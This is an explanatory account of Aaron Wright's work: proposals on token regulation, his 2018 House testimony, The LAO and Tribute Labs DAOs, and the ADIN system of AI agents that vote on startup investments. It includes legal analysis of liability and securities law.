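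A token that pays the listing fees on a baseball card website looks like a prepaid ticket if the site sells it to collectors without mentioning that its price might rise. If the site instead pitches it to hedge funds with a price forecast, the token looks like a security.

Rohr and Wright also wanted an exemption designed for tokens sold as investments, and legal protection for exchanges that list a token they reasonably believe is lawfully sold to the public. An exchange would have to remove the token if that belief proved wrong.

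The factors would help in clear cases, but a seller whose buyers include both collectors and speculators would still have to guess how the SEC would weigh the factors. The paper has better evidence that projects move abroad, since Chinese companies continued selling tokens from other countries after China banned token sales in 2017. Rohr and Wright conceded that token sales carry a risk of fraud, but argued that consumer protection agencies could police the tokens that weren't securities.

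### The February 2018 testimony

On 14 February 2018 Wright presented these arguments to the House Science Committee's Oversight Subcommittee and its Research and Technology Subcommittee. The other witnesses came from IBM, Walmart and two government bodies.

Wright warned the members that people could use blockchains to coordinate crimes, including through autonomous software. His "greatest present concern" was currencies such as Monero, which make money laundering easier by hiding who paid whom. He also said that entrepreneurs were avoiding securities law with the help of "complicit lawyers" who put form over substance. His project had made a similar criticism of the SAFT.

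He nonetheless proposed light rules. He asked for a "predictable, minimalist, consistent, and simple legal environment" and for technology-neutral regulation, which would apply the same rule to an activity whether or not it used a blockchain. He also wanted developers to be able to build new systems that fix blockchains' technical limits "without fear of regulatory scrutiny".

That last request is hard to reconcile with his warnings. Wright had just told the subcommittees about new exchanges that could run with no operator to watch for illegal trades. Such exchanges would leave regulators with the same problem as with the casino.

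Wright's most concrete proposal was a National Blockchain Commission, which would hold hearings, look for ways to fund research and draw up common principles for federal agencies. Daniel Lipinski, a Democrat from Illinois, asked him to expand on it. In *Beyond Bitcoin* (2018), the House Science Committee's official record, Wright replied that agencies had already issued competing interpretations of the law, and that a few shared principles had served the internet well in the 1990s. Chris Jaikaran, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, agreed that the government had no common approach yet. Congress appears never to have created the commission.

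### Industry and advisory roles

The subcommittee's chairman introduced Wright as a law professor. Wright said, both aloud and in his written statement, that he was also developing OpenLaw with ConsenSys and advising James-Lubin's company, BlockApps.

He also chaired the legal working group of the Enterprise Ethereum Alliance, an association of companies interested in Ethereum. Ten large law firms, including Cooley, joined the group in 2017, and JPMorgan Chase and ConsenSys also took part. Wright told Coinspeaker that the group would be a "neutral space" for developing standards for smart legal agreements, which OpenLaw also made.

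Wright also helped organise the Brooklyn Project, an industry effort to write standards for token sales. The podcast site Goodpods lists him as a co-founder of the project and gives its aims as promoting the token economy and protecting consumers.

Lawmakers therefore knew that Wright worked with companies that stood to gain from lighter rules. They knew less about how much he stood to gain himself, since his prepared statement did not mention pay or shares. The statement also called OpenLaw "an academic project". OpenLaw's website describes a company that sells services to businesses, with Wright as chief executive, although that page is undated and may be later than the hearing. But Wright had also publicly criticised a popular way of selling tokens, and he told Congress about misconduct in his own industry and profession.

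Wright also advised the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that oversees futures and similar contracts. His speaker biography for SALT, a finance conference, mentions a seat on the CFTC's technology advisory committee but gives no dates. The CFTC's *Members of the Technology Advisory Committee as of February 12, 2018* (2018), dated two days before the hearing, does not include him, so he most likely joined later.

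## The LAO, Tribute Labs and AI investing agents, 2020 to 2026

Suppose the twenty baseball fans resell a stolen card, and its true owner wins $40,000 from them in court. Their program holds only $10,000. If the fans never set up a company, the owner could try to collect the other $30,000 from any one of them.

Wright (2021) explained in *The Rise of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that American law would likely treat a profit-making DAO as a general partnership, the default form for people who go into business together without registering anything. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts. The law firm O'Melveny's 2022 briefing, *Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Overview*, called this the prevailing view among lawyers and cited the CFTC's case against Ooki DAO, in which the agency treated members as personally liable for the group's debts.

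A DAO that shares profits must also consider securities law. The SEC concluded in 2017 that the tokens of The DAO were securities. Wright's article described a registration rule that could apply to a popular DAO almost immediately. The rule covers a company with more than $10 million in assets if 2,000 people hold its shares, or if 500 holders are not "accredited investors". Accredited investors are people or firms wealthy enough that the law lets them buy unregistered securities. For an individual, that broadly means an income above $200,000 a year or more than $1 million in assets besides a home.

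### The LAO's terms

Wright's answer was The LAO, a fund for Ethereum startups that OpenLaw announced in Berlin in September 2019 and opened in late April 2020. Its members vote through smart contracts, and a Delaware limited liability company serves as the legal wrapper. Such a company owes its own debts, so creditors can normally claim the fund's money but not the members' personal assets. In an interview carried by Cryptonewz (2019), Wright said the wrapper also clarified how members should account for tax.

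Delaware suited the project because its law gives the members of such a company unusual freedom to write their own rules. Since 2004 the law has expressly let them drop fiduciary duties, which oblige managers to put the owners' interests first, and this helps a group that has no managers.

The LAO dealt with securities law by admitting only accredited investors. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Smart Contract-Based $2.5m LAO Fund Seeks Investors* (2020), up to 100 of them could buy 1% blocks at $25,000 each, and nobody could own more than 9%. By the opening, the minimum purchase was 120 ether, or roughly $23,000, according to CoinDesk's *OpenLaw Launches First 'Legal DAO' for Distributed VC Investments* (2020). Wright later gave the limit as 99 members and attributed it to American regulation. He probably meant the rule that generally exempts private funds with no more than 100 owners from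 registering as investment companies.

These limits excluded most of the people who might have joined the original DAO. Only a year earlier, Rohr and Wright had published an article with "the Democratization of Public Capital" in its title. OpenLaw hoped the restriction would loosen and, in its statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Smart Contract Co. OpenLaw Launches ‘The DAO Mark II’ -> The LAO* (2019), imagined "publicly traded venture capital funds", which would be very different from a fund with 99 members.

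An investment went through these steps:

1. Any member could nominate a startup through The LAO's web application.
2. Members could investigate the startup before voting. ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, noted that The LAO had no formal process for this.
3. Members voted on the investment and its terms, and a majority decided.
4. Members who disagreed could leave and take back their share of the unspent money, which programmers call "rage quitting".
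5. The fund paid the startup, usually in ether, and received shares recorded as tokens.

#### Example – A member leaves after losing a vote

The price is The LAO's opening minimum, on the assumption that it bought a 1% block. The other figures are invented.

All 100 blocks have sold at 120 ether each, so members have contributed 12,000 ether. The fund has spent 3,000 ether on startups and still holds 9,000. A majority votes to put 600 ether into a video game company. One member, who paid 240 ether for two blocks, expects the game to flop.

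The member quits before the payment and takes 2% of the unspent 9,000 ether, or 180 ether. The member's other 60 ether is already invested in startups. The remaining members go ahead with 8,820 ether.

If the fund had already spent 9,000 ether, the same member would have recovered only 60.

Rage quitting gives members of a new fund the "strong downside risk protection" that Wright described in his article, but that protection shrinks with every investment. If votes are proportional to contributions, as Wright said they are in many DAOs, six members at the 9% ceiling would hold 54% of the votes and could outvote everyone else.

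In *The LAO demystified*, Byrne (2019) doubted that software could replace a manager. Someone would still have to sign company filings, instruct lawyers and answer subpoenas, and he expected this to fall to OpenLaw or to all the members jointly. He also rejected OpenLaw's idea of checking investors' wealth through Chainlink, a service that feeds outside data to smart contracts, arguing that the law does not work that way.

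Wright said the members would manage the fund and OpenLaw was "simply helping to administer" it. That put the members formally in charge, but 99 investors voting from their phones would still depend on OpenLaw for much of the routine work Byrne described.

### Flamingo DAO and the change of name

By January 2021 The LAO had backed about 30 projects. OpenLaw had also launched Flamingo DAO, which collects non-fungible tokens (NFTs), unique digital tokens that often record who owns a digital artwork. That month Wright told the podcast Epicenter that three or four more DAOs were on the way.

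The DAO business soon overtook OpenLaw's original one. At the Mainnet 2021 conference in New York, Wright announced that OpenLaw would become Tribute Labs and focus on DAOs. "We found a spot," he said, according to Decrypt's *Ethereum Startup OpenLaw Rebrands, Aims to Be a DAO Incubator* (2021). The company had launched or was forming eight DAOs.

In its own announcement later that year, Tribute Labs put the number at nearly ten, with one or two more coming every month. Members had contributed over $150 million in ether, backed more than 150 projects and bought thousands of NFTs. The original DAO had raised a similar amount in a single fund in 2016.

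According to the announcement, the DAOs' holdings were also worth far more than members had put in. This is weak evidence that the members chose well. Ether was then close to a record high and the NFT market was booming, so a fund that had just bought and held ether would also have looked successful.

Tribute Labs pitched its DAOs as giving every member a say in choosing investments, unlike a typical venture capital fund, where a few general partners choose and the limited partners only supply money. The company also published a kit of reusable smart contracts, which it called a "WordPress for DAOs", so that other groups could build their own DAOs.

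Union Square Ventures (USV), a conventional venture capital fund, has invested in Tribute Labs. The amount and date of the investment are not public. According to The Slow Hunch's summary of his 2025 interview on USV's podcast, Wright described DAOs as the successor to the joint stock company and predicted that they could eventually coordinate millions of people.

### The 2021 article's doubts about wrappers

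Although Wright was a founder of OpenLaw, he had reservations about legal documents in the 2021 article. He wrote that a written agreement can misdescribe the smart contract it accompanies, which was also a problem with OpenLaw's sample contract. Written agreements also cost money, and hiring a lawyer defeats part of the purpose of a group that wants to run on code.

The LAO had both of these problems. Wright's preferred remedy was for states to adapt company law so that DAOs could have limited liability without giving up their own form of governance. Vermont had already let limited liability companies declare themselves "blockchain-based" and govern themselves partly through code. Wright conceded that ordinary company law arguably allowed this, but thought a clear statute would reassure investors.

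He also conceded that code leaves gaps, which ordinary company law fills with broad duties such as loyalty and good faith. A DAO that relies on code alone has no equivalent, and the article contains no proposal for supplying one without involving lawyers again.

Lawmakers have moved somewhat toward Wright's position. Wyoming's law giving DAOs legal status took effect in July 2021. In May 2026, de la Roche Wills (2026) completed a review for the secretariat of UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, that compared existing laws and discussed a model law on DAOs for countries to adopt. Such a law would make a legal wrapper cheaper to obtain.

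### The cost of attention

Wright had doubts about the voting too. A blockchain makes it easy to cast and count votes, but members still have to read about and consider each proposal. He warned in his article that the friction of constant voting "may ultimately hobble these organizations". He told Epicenter that the demand on members' attention was the one burden of coordination that a blockchain couldn't remove.

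Wright compared DAOs with Wikipedia, where by his estimate only about 2% of users ever clicked the edit button. In The LAO and Flamingo, 60% to 70% of members took part, which he put down partly to how much money they had at stake. That is plausible, but these were also small groups of wealthy enthusiasts, so their turnout is weak evidence of what would happen in a DAO with 100,000 members. Turnout is also a poor measure of judgment, because members can vote on a startup without reading its accounts.

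Wright mentioned several possible remedies in the article and the interview:

- **Delegation.** Members hand their votes to someone with time to study the proposals, a sort of "protocol politician". The LAO's software already allowed this.
- **Silence as consent.** A proposal passes unless somebody objects, so members only have to watch for bad ones.
- **Conviction voting.** A vote gains weight the longer a member keeps supporting the same proposal.
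- **Quadratic voting.** Members can buy extra votes on matters they care about, at a steeply rising price. In the usual version one vote costs one credit, two cost four and three cost nine.
- **Prediction markets.** Members bet on how a decision would turn out, and the group follows the odds.

Delegation and treating silence as consent reduce the number of people who must pay attention. The other methods mostly change how the group combines opinions, which would not help much if those opinions were uninformed. With all of these methods, members still have to do the reading, a job Tribute Labs later gave to AI.

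### How ADIN works

ADIN is an investing system that Tribute Labs opened to investors in June 2025. Wright described it that week on *NET Society*, a podcast he hosts with Priyanka Desai, Chris Furlong and Derek Edwards. The setting was friendly, since Desai is also at Tribute Labs, Furlong belongs to The LAO, and Edwards had just signed up to use ADIN.

Wright said work on ADIN had begun more than a year earlier as a way to automate due diligence, the research an investor does before buying. By June 2025 ADIN had grown into a longer process.

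ADIN starts with a startup's pitch deck, the slides that founders show to investors. It searches for more information and writes a report. A separate agent can question the founders, and ADIN then reruns the report with their answers. ADIN also predicts the company's post-money valuation, which is its value including the new investment.

Five AI agents then vote on whether to invest. One looks for network effects, which make a product more useful as more people join. Another evaluates the technology, and a third assesses whether the company could become a monopoly. The fourth examines the finances, including whether the business makes money on each sale, and the last evaluates the company as a traditional value investor would. Finally, ADIN considers the fund's size, its interests and how much it has already spent, and recommends how much to invest.

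Wright said the early versions had predicted valuations "pretty well", often for companies whose value the system did not already know, which encouraged Tribute Labs to go further. But this test is fairly easy. Wright said early-stage companies usually raise money at valuations between $10 million and $30 million or $40 million, so someone who knew nothing about a company in that range could guess $20 million and be within a factor of two.

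A valuation also reflects what other investors think today. A venture fund makes its best returns when it disagrees with them and is right, so reproducing current valuations does not yet show that a system can find underpriced companies.

The vote may add less than it appears to. If each of the five agents judged companies correctly 60% of the time and made its mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 68% of the time. But all five work from the same report. If it contains a founder's false sales figure, they may all be wrong together, and the majority would do no better than a single agent. The different viewpoints help more with questions of judgment, such as how much a patent matters, than with errors of fact.

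### Wright's forecast and the evidence for it

Wright predicted on the podcast that systems like ADIN would eventually be "some of, if not the best investors on the planet" in private markets. He compared the change to the rise of computerised hedge funds in the late 1980s and 1990s, and to *Moneyball*, the story of a baseball team that chose players by statistics instead of scouts' impressions.

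Edwards asked whether startups have enough data for this. Baseball statisticians had decades of batting averages to work with, but a new company may have little more than a website and a plan. Wright thought human impressions would always matter, though he expected software to capture some of them, for example by analysing how a founder sounds on a call. He also argued that scouts and venture capitalists both favour people from the right schools, and that an algorithm might find good candidates they miss. But a model trained on past investments could also learn that preference.

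By June 2025, Tribute Labs had started to look at whether ADIN could predict growth and returns. Wright called its accuracy "a little bit hard to evaluate", but his gut feeling was that it was probably better than most humans doing the same job. He gave no figures, and could hardly have had any for returns yet, since startups commonly take years to succeed or fail.

Wright saw venture capital's low success rate as an advantage, because a fund can be wrong most of the time and still do well. But it also makes ADIN harder to assess. If one investment in thirty produces most of the profit, a fund needs a great many investments before anyone can tell skill from luck. A fairer early test would compare ADIN's votes on every startup it reviewed, including those it turned down, with human investors' choices from the same list.

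Desai said some of the communities Tribute Labs supported had performed well and others less so, and that DAOs had generally lacked the "autonomous" part of their name. ADIN was meant to provide that autonomy. The plan was to test it in a DAO, with ADIN "sitting in the middle" while members adjusted its settings and checked its work "on the edges".

The plan resembled the fully autonomous organizations in De Filippi and Wright's book, except that it kept people involved alongside the algorithm. It could save members a lot of reading, provided they still read enough to notice when the report was wrong. Members who joined to avoid studying startups may not be well suited to checking software that studies startups for them.

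### AI agents as participants

Wright said on the podcast that many people treat AI agents as servants. He expected agents to become more autonomous and to take part in decisions with opinions of their own. But he "never bought" the idea that AI would automate everything, and he thought people and AI would make the best decisions together. He also expected AI to keep making things up for a long time, so he wanted quality checks between steps, as on a production line.

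He was more worried for programmers, who he thought would find it very hard to keep up with AI. Tribute Labs has since moved towards automating programming work, and by May 2026 its code page listed a program in which AI agents review proposed software changes and fix some of the faults they find.

In a January 2026 episode by Edwards, Furlong and colleagues, Wright was excited that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He expected advances in mathematics to lead to new physics and then new materials. The episode also covered software built around agents and, according to its summary, how such tools might give individuals more control over their lives online.

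Wright does not appear to have taken a public position on the legal status of AI agents. He came closest in the Epicenter interview, when he asked whether an algorithm that coordinates people or machines should be responsible for harm, or whether its manufacturer should. He did not answer, but said that people tend to find somebody to hold responsible.

Deborah DeMott, a law professor at Duke University, argued in 2026 that AI systems of this kind are tools, not agents in the legal sense. A legal agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. An estate agent who secretly takes money from the buyer has betrayed the seller, who can sue. ADIN's monopoly agent cannot agree to anything and has no money to pay damages.

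Wright and DeMott could both be right, because an agent's vote can influence a decision even if the agent isn't responsible for it. If the five agents backed a fraudulent startup, the people or companies that used them would be responsible under DeMott's argument.

That could mean the DAO's members, who adopted the recommendation, or Tribute Labs, which built the system. In 2019 Wright could say that the members made the investment decisions and his company only handled administration. Software that recommends how much to invest in each startup goes beyond administration, and American law generally requires anyone paid for advice about securities to register as an investment adviser or qualify for an exemption. Tribute Labs could argue more convincingly that ADIN only aids the members' decisions if the members regularly overruled it.
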